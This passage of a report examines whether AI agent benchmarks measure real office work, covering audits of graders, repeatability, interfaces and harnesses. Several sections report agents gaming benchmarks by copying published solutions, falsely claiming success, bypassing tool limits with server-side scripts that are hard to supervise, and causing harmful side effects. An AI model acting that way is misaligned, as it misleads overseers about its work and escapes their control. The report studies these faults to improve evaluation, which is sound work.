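But the consistency that makes exact grading possible also makes the company less realistic. In the supplier example, the warehouse and the finance department disagree about a cost, and finding that disagreement is the most important part of the work. Era by Eon's checks are meant to stop its systems from disagreeing about shared facts. The generator adds flaws such as duplicates, blanks and inconsistent spelling to 3% of records, but these are much easier to recognise than two credible documents with different figures. The builders could plant such contradictions and record which source is right, but they would have to write a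 convincing reason for each one.

Eon also measures realism. Its average scorecard result for 23 generated companies rose from 60.3 to 99.1 out of 100 after the improvements, and the share of records with obvious signs of automatic generation fell from 55.2% to zero. However, the generator and the scorecard use the same table of target statistics, so a high score shows only that the generator hits its targets. The targets themselves could be wrong, and three of the 13 are estimates without a source. Gruenbaum and colleagues also say that detecting no obvious signs of generation doesn't prove that the data would pass for real.

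The text is probably the weakest part, because the generator fills in templates. In one very large company, the most common line in the call transcripts still appears 631 times after the improvements. An agent that must judge from a conversation whether a customer is about to leave would learn little from such transcripts.

The published results don't cover research over documents. Nine models answered 33 questions about sales, support and call records, three times each. The builders left out 26 of the 67 candidate questions because they were about documents and other unstructured material, which the agents in this test couldn't access.

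Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7%. With so few questions, this difference could be due to chance, but the models failed in different ways. In 99 attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 gave no wrong answers, but it wrongly said that a question had no answer ten times and failed to produce an answer 13 times. GPT-5.6 Sol always replied, but 17 of its answers were wrong. A manager might well prefer Claude's failures, because a missing answer is easier to notice than a wrong one.

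The models scored 92.6% on simple filtering but averaged only 3.7% on questions that required several linked steps. The second category may contain only one question, since 3.7% equals one correct answer in 27, and nine models answering one question in three runs give 27 answers. Each agent also had at most 40 tool calls per question and saw no more than 8,000 characters of each result. These limits could make it hard to add up hundreds of calls, even for an agent that knew what to do.

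*Sales Research Agent and Sales Research Bench* (2026) describes a sample sales database that Microsoft based on problems it saw at its customers. Many customers add their own tables next to the standard ones, often with similar names, so an agent can easily query the wrong one. A tidy invented company would lack this confusion. But the published example asks for the average win rate in a sales territory, which a database query can answer without any judgment about what the company should do.

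### Public documents and private test sets

Real public documents avoid the problem of artificial text. Nobody designed the Treasury's revisions to test an agent, and outsiders can check every answer against the original page. However, models may learn the material in training. They score under 5% on OfficeQA Pro from memory, which suggests that training has not yet spoiled the benchmark, probably because its questions require calculations across many tables. Gemini's results on Mr.LHDR show that the risk is real when a question depends on well-known facts. Public archives also have no access restrictions, so benchmarks built on them can't test whether an agent would realise that a document exists in a folder it can't open.

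A company can avoid both problems by testing agents on its own files, as Salesforce did in the study of early stopping. The records were real, and three experienced salespeople helped choose the questions. This is probably the best way for a company to find out whether an agent is useful to its own staff. But other people have to trust the result, because they can't inspect the files, repeat the test or check the grading for errors. Salesforce was also testing a system that its own researchers had built.

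The study depended only partly on private data. With only public web search, the agent gave usable answers to 71.9% of the questions, and access to internal sources raised this to 82.1%. A separate score for the use of internal knowledge gave points for features such as company terminology and named contacts at the customer. These features show that the agent had access to private records, but not that it drew the right conclusion from them. The study also did not enforce access permissions, so it could not show how the agent would handle a restricted folder.

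A company could approximate the missing test with a decision it has already made. It would give the agent the files as they stood at the time, with the same access rights as the analyst who did the work. People who know the case would then grade the agent's advice and the analyst's report without knowing which was which. They would have to judge both by the evidence available at the time, because the outcome of a decision doesn't reliably show whether it was a good one. An independent tester could run this test inside several companies and publish the scores but not the files.

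## What audits of the tasks and graders found

Several groups have audited public benchmarks by looking for faults in the tasks, rerunning the graders on saved work and repeating the same tasks many times. Most of these benchmarks involve software, websites or science, so only some of the findings apply directly to WorkArena, OSWorld, CRMArena-Pro and DRBench.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

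In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers a benchmark's tasks, its grading, and how openly its builders report its weaknesses. They collected 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI developers had used to present new models or that had won academic awards. They based the checklist on good practice from these benchmarks, faults that other researchers had reported, and their own experience building benchmarks.

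They then applied the checklist to ten benchmarks with public code, including OSWorld, τ-bench, SWE-bench Verified and WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites such as a forum. Each benchmark got one point for each item it satisfied. They also ran experiments to confirm the faults they found. Seven of the ten had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

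The faults raised some scores and lowered others. In OSWorld, website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. That is probably an upper limit, because 13 is 28% of 46 and the agent could have lost that much only if it would otherwise have completed all 13 tasks. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, the loss would be at most 3.5 points.

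WebArena's scores were 1.4 to 5.2 points too high because its text matching and its model judge were too lenient. In one task, the judge accepted an answer that gave two parts of a journey adding up to 53 minutes, although the correct travel time was 63 minutes.

In τ-bench's airline section, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, more than the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o, so a score of 35% was no evidence that an agent could do the work. Subtracting 38 points from every score would be too large a correction, because a competent agent would also pass many of the deliberately impossible requests by correctly refusing them.

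The checklist awards some points based on what the builders wrote about their checks, which is a weakness. OSWorld's paper described checks by human experts, so the benchmark got full marks for verifying that its tasks were solvable. But by that same month, users had reported about 300 problems.

### Four kinds of fault

The table uses the packaging supplier to illustrate the faults that auditors look for.

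| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The task cannot be solved as written | The agent must copy the end date from a signed contract, but the builders forgot to include the contract | Too low |
| The grader rejects a correct result | The agent reports a cost of "€90,000", but the answer key accepts only "90000" | Too low |
| The agent passes without doing the work | The agent must compare three quotes, but names the cheapest supplier without opening any of them | Too high |
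| The pass does not recur | The agent renews the right contract once, then picks the wrong one in the next two runs | Too high if the good run is the one on record |

An audit usually looks for only some of these problems. Reviewers who recheck only failures can raise scores but not lower them, and the reverse is true if they recheck only passes.

### Failures that were not the agent's fault

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, rechecked only failed runs. Two language models read the full record of each of the 150, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

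| Benchmark | Failures checked | Correct work rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

One of the OSWorld tasks asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. The runs in this sample used the version XLANG Lab repaired in 2025, so the repairs did not remove every fault. If 17.5% of an agent's recorded failures were wrong, as in this sample, a reported score of 60% would correspond to a true score of 67%, assuming that all the agent's passes were deserved and that it could have done the broken tasks.

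WorkArena's result is encouraging, and it makes sense because the checks compare database records with values stated in the instructions. But with only 24 failures, the true error rate could still be above 10%.

The auditors also disagreed. On the 104 runs that all the auditors reviewed, one model judged that 7.7% of the failures had been graded wrongly, while one group of people put the figure at 20.2%. These runs were harder to judge than average, but the range shows that an audit's error rate is an estimate.

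Rejecting correct work can also change which model ranks higher. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compares rule-based grading with the judgments of experts who reviewed the same runs. The rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o on WebArena and WorkArena++, but the experts found that GPT-4o had completed more tasks on both. Using a model judge instead would not have solved the problem, because it overestimated the success of almost every agent.

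### Passes without the intended work

The way a test is run can sometimes let an agent score well without the ability being tested, for instance if the agent has access to a published answer. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a failure of protocol validity. The study examined 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks, mostly in software, web research and science.

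A model judge looked for evidence that an agent had used a shortcut in a test and that the grader had given credit for the result. It also flagged runs in which the grader had accepted invalid work. In total, it flagged 431 runs, or 18%, but 331 of these came from one benchmark, Frontier Science, where agents had mostly found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. In the rest of the sample, it flagged 100 of 1,891 runs, or about 5%.

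Neither percentage is an estimate for agent benchmarks in general. The Frontier Science sample contained only passes, and for five other benchmarks the researchers had selected runs that already looked suspicious. In a check of 53 Frontier Science runs, the judge also missed nine of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of 12 honest ones.

In five cases, Shao and colleagues could compare the original score with one obtained without the shortcut or after a repair. The original scores were too high by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most extreme case, an empty submission had received full marks. These five cases don't establish how large the effect usually is.

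Whether something counts as a shortcut depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Copying a published solution undermines a test of independent scientific reasoning, but in DRBench, finding the right article is part of the task, even if that article already answers the question.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, developed four checks for a recorded pass:

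1. The benchmark's own grader gives the same result when it runs again on the saved files.
2. The records show a calculation or source behind the answer.
3. The agent's final message does not falsely claim success.
4. The agent gets the same grade (pass, partial or fail) in five repeated runs.

They applied these checks to Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long professional tasks from 11 fields, and to Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Each benchmark had results from five models.

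| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Passes that cleared checks 1 and 4 | 34 | 90 |
| Passes that cleared all four checks | 19 (23%) | 76 (42%) |

One of the 19 was a finance task about pricing options. The grader confirmed the result, the records accounted for all 60 values, and the agent passed all five repeated runs.

The other 65 passes may still have been deserved. On Agents' Last Exam, 34 passes failed the first check, but ten of those were on tasks whose graders could not run again offline, and one remained unverified. In the other 23, the grader rejected saved work that the benchmark had recorded as a pass. Random variation in the graders probably doesn't explain this, because they gave identical verdicts in five reruns on the same files. Missing or altered files might explain some of the 23.

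In the second check, Sediqin and colleagues found answers with no traceable work behind them in one of the 22 recorded passes they assessed for Claude Opus 5 and in ten of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. They reviewed all 49 such verdicts for GPT-5.6 Sol, including those on failed tasks, and confirmed every one. The verdict doesn't imply that the model intended to cheat.

The third check matters to anyone who relies on an agent's report of its own work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 falsely claimed success on 55 of 97 tasks, though about half of these claims were overstatements not tied to a concrete defect. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 falsely claimed success on four.

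### Passes that do not recur

Some passes are genuine but hard to repeat. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of Agent S3 with GPT-5 on OSWorld. The agent completed about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% in all ten runs.

They also ran three models three times each, with the original instructions and with clearer ones.

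| Model | Average of single runs | Passed all three runs | Average with clearer instructions | Passed all three with clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 73.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 68.1% | 57.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 55.5% | 38.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all three runs on 61.2% of the tasks. If it had an independent 70.2% chance on every task in every run, that figure would have been only 35% (0.702^3). This means that it could do many tasks dependably and was erratic on a smaller group. A company could give the agent the dependable tasks and keep the others for its staff, but it would need repeated runs to tell them apart.

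The clearer instructions helped every model, so some of the inconsistency came from having to guess what the user wanted. But Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote those instructions using the grading script, so part of the gain may come from telling the agent what the grader would check. By contrast, removing the randomness in how a model chooses its words made two smaller models more consistent and a third model less consistent.

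Newer models also pass tasks inconsistently. On Terminal-Bench, Sediqin and colleagues found that 21 of Claude Fable 5.1's 43 recorded passes were not repeated in all five runs. This is a strict standard, since an agent with a 90% chance of passing each run would pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9^5).

Five runs are also a small sample. In one set of repeats on Agents' Last Exam, 25% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks changed grade, and in another set, on 50 of the same tasks, 46% changed.

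### How grading errors change a score

Suppose an agent really completes a share *a* of the tasks. The grader rejects a share *f* of the correct results and accepts a share *g* of the incorrect ones. The reported score is then:

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*g*

The table shows the scores three agents would get on 100 tasks if the grader rejected 10% of correct results and accepted 15% of incorrect ones.

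| Tasks really completed | Correct but rejected | Incorrect but accepted | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 12 | 30% |
| 60 | 6 | 6 | 60% |
| 80 | 8 | 3 | 75% |

The grader made 12 mistakes, but they cancel out, so the score of 60% is correct. The grader scores the weakest agent too high and the strongest too low, which shrinks a real gap of 60 points between them to 45.

Grading errors can also give equally good agents different scores. Suppose two agents each complete 60 of 100 tasks correctly, and the grader accepts 5% of the incorrect results from both. One agent usually writes dates and amounts in the expected format, so the grader rejects only 5% of its correct results. The other often uses a different format, and the grader rejects 12% of its correct results. The first agent would score 59.0% and the second 54.8%.

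Even with a perfect grader, a gap of this size could be due to chance. Suppose two equally good agents get the same result on 80 of 100 tasks, and only one of them succeeds on each of the other 20, with either agent equally likely to be the one. A gap of at least four points would appear about half the time.

BIRD tests whether a system can turn plain-language questions into database queries. An outside review found that 11.65% of its stored queries were wrong. Allowing for these errors and for chance, Zhu and colleagues estimated that the top system, which scored 74.9%, could have a true rank anywhere from first to 13th. The system listed in 13th place scored 69.0%.

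### Repairs and their cost

In response to such findings, XLANG Lab revised OSWorld's tasks and changed checks that rejected valid solutions. For OSWorld 2.0, the builders wrote tests for the graders, had people complete every task again, and removed tasks that *OSWorld 2.0* describes as still "infeasible or ambiguous" after revision.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) test graders more systematically in *Veritas*. They give each grader a correct solution, an attempt that changed nothing and attempts with deliberate flaws. On some benchmarks, they also delete the grader's checks one at a time to see whether a flawed attempt then passes. For the supplier's contract, a builder could submit a correct renewal, an untouched database and a renewal with the wrong end date. If the grader accepts the wrong date, it needs another check.

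This work takes a lot of labor. The OSWorld revision took about ten people two months. Zhang and colleagues also describe the review of SWE-bench, in which 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The review discarded 68.3% of the tasks overall. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder, but a year later researchers found that 26 of them still had tests that accepted faulty repairs.

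Language models can write graders more cheaply, but not yet well enough to replace this kind of review. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between their system's graders and the official ones on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.79 for a newer version of τ-bench and 0.47 for Terminal-Bench.

Repairing a benchmark also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. *Surfer 2* (2025), which introduces a computer-use agent, reports that the agent's developers corrected 71 WebArena tasks and replaced text matching with a vote among five model judges. These changes may well have improved the test, but a higher score could reflect the new grading as much as the new agent. The developers were also testing their own product, so they had an interest in the result.

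If only the grader has changed, builders can apply the new version to saved runs and publish both scores. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) takes a similar approach. Reviewers keep the original score and change a failure to a success only if evidence beyond the agent's own claim of success shows that the agent met the requirements and the grader was at fault.

If the instructions or files have changed, the agents have to do the tasks again. One run of Claude Opus 4.8 on all 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks cost about $7,800 at launch prices, so builders are unlikely to repeat every old run.

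### Audits of the four benchmarks

Outsiders have examined OSWorld more thoroughly than the other three benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues tested its Chrome tasks, Epoch AI inspected every task in a later version, Dong and colleagues rechecked failures, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured repeatability. Nobody has similarly rechecked a large random sample of its recorded passes, so there is better evidence on whether its scores are too low than on whether they are too high.

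No check of WorkArena has covered all its tasks. Dong and colleagues reviewed 24 failures, and *AgentRewardBench* covers a sample of runs on WorkArena++.

CRMArena-Pro and DRBench appear to have had no outside audit of their tasks and graders. CRMArena-Pro had Salesforce users rate its records, but not its answer key. DRBench compared its judge with human graders, which doesn't show whether the expected findings were the right ones.

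Reviewers could estimate the error rate of CRMArena-Pro's answer key from a random sample of its 4,280 questions. If they checked 100 answers and found ten mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between 6% and 17%. DRBench would be harder to audit because reviewers would have to read each task's files and decide for themselves which facts a good report should contain.

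## Whether scores carry over to other interfaces, tests and paid work

Even a correct score measures only one model in one harness on one set of tasks. An employer wants to know how the agent would perform with different software, on different tasks, and in paid work.

### The same models through three interfaces

The clearest evidence about interfaces comes from *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, a paper by ServiceNow researchers. They ran the same models on 729 tasks in ServiceNow, GitLab (where programmers store and review code) and ERPNext (an open-source system for accounts, stock and orders). In the browser, the agent clicked and typed as an employee would. With a fixed tool set, it chose from ready-made operations such as listing or updating records. In a terminal, it wrote its own commands and sent them to the software's API, which other programs use to make requests.

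The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column divides the average cost of an attempt by the success rate.

| Interface | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | All tasks | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 77.6% | 81.9% | 81.6% | 79.9% | $3.97 | $4.97 |
| Fixed tool set | 16.1% | 46.8% | 68.9% | 39.2% | $0.58 | $1.48 |
| Terminal | 79.1% | 80.2% | 76.8% | 78.7% | $1.22 | $1.55 |
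| One general tool | 79.5% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 79.2% | $0.25 | $0.32 |

Agents succeeded about as often in the browser as in the terminal, but the browser cost three times as much because the model had to read long descriptions of every page. The fixed tool set cost less per attempt than the terminal, but agents failed so often with it that each completed task cost almost as much.

The tool set failed mainly because it lacked necessary operations. One agent asked to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing the order, so it filed a support ticket instead. The 83 ServiceNow tools included none for ordering from the catalogue, reading a dashboard or logging in as another user. Such gaps affected 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. On 12 tasks, the agent got around the limits by creating a script that ran on the platform's own server, which is harder for a company to supervise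 than an ordinary tool call.

Of the 444 tasks that all three interfaces supported, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 60.0% with the tool set and about 79% with each of the other two. Much of the remaining gap came from tools that let the agent set only some of a record's fields, perhaps a handful of the dozens on a form.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave the agent a single general tool that could send any request to the API. The agent did as well with this tool as with the terminal, at about a fifth of the cost. ERPNext's tool set, the best of the three, also had only seven tools, but they worked on every type of record. The problem was therefore the tools' narrow scope rather than tool use itself. The researchers used open-source tool sets without modifying them, and a better one would presumably have scored higher.

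Claude Opus 4.6 came first with every interface, but the order of the other models changed. The table shows success rates across all 729 tasks, including those of two smaller models that anyone can download.

| Model | Browser | Fixed tool set | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | 39.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | 38.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | 32.9% | 72.7% |
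| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 37.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.8% | 31.9% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.0% | 23.4% | 46.1% |

Among the four leading models, scores depended more on the interface than on the model, which a buyer who compared only models would have missed. Switching from the tool set to the terminal raised each model's score by 35 to 40 points, while the four were at most 11 points apart within any one interface. Their ranking also changed with the interface. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last of the four in the browser but second in the terminal.

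The smaller models did much worse in the browser than in the terminal. Qwen3.6-27B completed only about a third of the tasks through a browser, although it scores 63.9% on OSWorld-Verified, where agents can often avoid clicking. A high OSWorld-Verified score is therefore weak evidence of skill with a browser.

### Equal scores with different abilities

Two agents with similar scores may complete different tasks. On the ServiceNow tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.4% in the browser and 73.6% in the terminal, but it completed 51 tasks only in the browser and 55 only in the terminal.

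On average across the four leading models, the terminal agents succeeded at creating records through forms 89% of the time, compared with 67% for the browser agents. But the terminal agents never managed to log in as another user, which the browser agents did 95% of the time. This takes two clicks in the browser, but it depends on cookies that none of the terminal agents copied.

An agent that always chose the better interface would have completed 89.1% of the ServiceNow tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both interfaces, it used the browser for most of its actions and scored 72.1%, no better than with either interface alone. Claude Opus 4.6 did benefit from having both, scoring 83.0%. More tools therefore help only if the model chooses well among them.

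A pass may not even carry over to another task of the same type. The ServiceNow tests include ten versions of each type of task, with different records and values. In the terminal, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 78.7% of the tasks on average, but it completed all ten versions for only 40.6% of the task types. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 9.1%. A company that automates laptop orders needs the agent to handle every order, so the all-ten figures are more relevant to it than the average.

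The usual scores may be too low in one respect, because most of the tests wipe the agent's memory after each task, whereas an employee learns from experience. When the researchers let Claude Sonnet 4.6 keep notes between tasks, its success rate rose by 3.4 points on ServiceNow and 5.3 points on ERPNext, and its cost on ServiceNow fell by 44%. The notes mostly recorded pitfalls, such as fields whose names differed from their on-screen labels. The researchers ran the tasks once, in a fixed order, so the exact gains are uncertain.

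These results apply to fairly simple work. Most of the tasks need only a few requests to a single system, and the researchers say they did not test long workflows or coordination between systems. DRBench compared getting files through applications with getting them from a folder, and its results suggest that the interface is a smaller cause of failure on research tasks.

### The harness and the bill

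*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses on a larger scale, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web use, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the benchmarks, so most earlier comparisons mixed the effects of the model with those of the harness.

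Harnesses designed for one benchmark usually score higher on it than a general-purpose harness does. With the same models, the specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. The general-purpose harness cost less in 20 of 24 comparisons. A company that builds one agent for many jobs will therefore probably get lower scores than a developer reports from a harness made for the test.

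The best harness also depended on the model. On a test of web tasks, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. Running the whole test cost $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use and $171 with GPT-5 in SeeAct, though their scores were within two points of each other. Both the model and the harness differed between these runs, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the ninefold difference in cost.

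Setting a model to reason for longer left its accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons. The most expensive model offered the best accuracy for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks.

Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the run logs for behaviour that the scores didn't reflect. One harness for τ-bench contained examples from the test itself, so they discarded its results. In other runs, agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. The benchmark gives such an agent zero, the same score as one that does nothing, although the difference would matter considerably to a customer. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the reasons for testing models and harnesses together still apply.

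### An office test that models have nearly solved

A fixed tool set can work very well if it covers the tasks. WorkBench, an office test from 2024, gives agents 26 tools for a calendar, an inbox, website statistics, customer records and a project board. Its 690 tasks are short requests, such as booking a meeting if certain work is overdue, and the test checks the end state after each one. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) repeated the test with 24 models.

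| Model | Tasks completed | Harmful side effects | Cost per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original 2024 result | 43% | 26% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | $35.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 2.5% | $18.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | 2.9% | $7.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% | $20.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.3% | 8.8% | $10.50 |
| Qwen3.5 | 70.7% | 21.4% | $0.30 |

The rise from 43% to 97.7% overstates the improvement in models. Styles and Miller corrected faulty tasks and answers, and GPT-4 scored 57% when they graded it on the new version. About 14 of the 55 points therefore came from changes to the test or the way they ran it, and about 41 came from better models. The old harness also had to extract the agent's action from ordinary text, and many early failures were replies in the wrong format.

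The newer models do much less damage overall, but most of Claude Fable 5's failures were still harmful. It failed about 16 tasks and caused harmful side effects in about 13 of them, while in 2024 GPT-4 caused them in fewer than half of its failures. These figures seem to contradict Styles and Miller's claim that the strongest agents now fail "almost entirely in harmless ways". A user of Claude Fable 5 will see far fewer mistakes, but most of them will be wrong actions rather than missing ones.

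Many of those actions may be minor. In one task, the agent had to book a meeting with a colleague if he had overdue work. His two unfinished tasks were due that day, so they weren't overdue, but the agent booked the meeting anyway. The same misreading would matter more if the action were a payment.

The top four models on WorkBench score within three points of each other, so the benchmark no longer separates the leading models well. It can still separate cheaper models and help buyers compare costs. For example, Claude Fable 5 completed about 15 more tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro but cost almost five times as much.

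The high scores show that leading models can carry out short, explicit requests in a small, tidy set of databases. They don't show how the same agents would handle a real inbox, which holds years of messages instead of 500. The scores may also partly reflect memorization, because Styles and Miller made all the tasks and answers public in 2024.

### From one benchmark to another

Claude Fable 5 completes 98% of the tasks on WorkBench, 86% on OSWorld-Verified and 51% on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where company policies are strict. All three test office work and check the results automatically, so a score on one doesn't predict the score on another.

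The order of the models carries over better. The table combines the WorkBench results with scores on the two versions of OSWorld.

| Model | WorkBench | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 86.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 83.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 78.7% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.3% | 72.1% | 8.3% |

The ranking is the same on all three, so a buyer who knew only the WorkBench ranking would have correctly predicted the order on much longer tasks. This is only weak evidence, because it covers four models, three of them from one company, and the stronger ones are mostly newer. It also doesn't show how well the models would do on a different kind of work.

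In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) examined whether training on one set of long tasks improves results on others. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, on 363 office-style tasks. These tasks involved spreadsheets, calendars, files and browsers, and typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. They tested the trained model on 40 similar tasks and on five benchmarks from other developers.

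| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 similar tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (choosing and calling tools) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

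The average gain on the outside tests was 5.4 points, about a third of the gain on similar tasks. The largest gain was on Toolathlon, which uses some of the same tools as the training tasks. If a developer reports a large improvement on a test that resembles the training material, a company with different work should expect a smaller improvement.

The gains in software repair are more interesting because the training included no software engineering. Mehta and colleagues compared how the model worked before and after training. In a library task, the untrained model checked its own partial list of 44 books and declared the catalogue complete, while the trained model compared two versions of the data and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of runs in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The habit of checking work before submitting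 it plausibly carried over because it is useful in almost any job.

Mehta and colleagues trained the model only once, and it completed only seven more of 40 similar tasks after training. The training also gave low-scoring runs some reward for using tools and finishing normally, so part of the improvement may come from the model attempting tasks more often.

The study shows that training can transfer, but not that a high score on one long-task benchmark predicts a high score on another. To test that, researchers would have to run many models on several such benchmarks, preferably in the same harness, and measure how closely the results agree.

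### Tests based on paid work

Three other benchmarks start from what professionals produce for an employer or client. The table shows the best results when they came out.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | OpenAI, 2025 | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, 2025 | Mercor, 2026 |
| Tasks | Work products from 44 occupations, designed by experienced professionals | 240 freelance projects, including design, architecture and data analysis | 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
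| Grading | Experts compare the result with a professional's, without knowing which is which | People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result | A model judge applies criteria written by professionals |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% as good as or better than the professional's (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% of projects acceptable (Manus) | 24.0% of tasks completed (Gemini 3 Flash) |

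These launch results tell us little about current agents, but the differences between them are more instructive. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out within weeks of each other, and both compared agents with paid professionals. GDPval suggested that AI was close to parity, while the Remote Labor Index suggested that it could do almost nothing.

Much of the contrast comes from the tasks. In GDPval, the agent receives a clear request with the necessary reference files and hands in one product, such as a spreadsheet or presentation. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took people almost 29 hours on average, and many require video, 3D models or technical drawings. A project also fails if one essential part is unusable. GDPval would be more informative for an office manager who mostly needs short documents, and the Remote Labor Index for one who commissions whole projects.

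Of the three, APEX-Agents comes closest to the missing test of long research over private data. Its agents work in simulated projects with folders, email and chat, so they must find the relevant files before they can answer. But the judge grades each task against fixed criteria, so it cannot fully credit a sound conclusion that the professionals did not foresee.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use human graders, who can assess qualities that a program cannot check, such as whether a presentation is persuasive. But they grade only the finished product at delivery, so the scores don't show whether the client later found an error, how much supervision the agent would need in a real job, or whether the agent's advice turned out to be useful.

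### Agents at work inside AI companies

The most detailed figures from everyday use come from AI companies, which track how their own researchers use agents. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that agents were taking on harder tasks and succeeding more often.

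Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports less encouraging results from OpenAI's November follow-up. Agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. These results are compatible with the earlier account, because an agent may complete some multi-day tasks with guidance and still fail most shorter ones alone. OpenAI sells agents, so it had little reason to make them look worse than they are.

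These figures are well below what benchmarks might suggest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. If OpenAI's agents complete slightly less than half of tasks that last two to four hours, their horizon in daily work is roughly two to four hours. METR's highest figure is about seven to 13 times as long.

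Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at a stricter standard of 80% success. Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. But the benchmark-based estimates are extrapolated from a general index of model ability rather than measured by testing the same models on METR's tasks, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

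METR's figures could be right even if the ratio is reliable, because the two sets of tasks differ and people may estimate their length differently. METR's tasks with checkable answers come with a clear goal, whereas a researcher's request may depend on months of earlier discussion. Researchers also choose what to give an agent. The success rate will understate what the agent can do if they do the easy tasks themselves and hand over the awkward ones, and overstate it if they hand over only what they expect to work.

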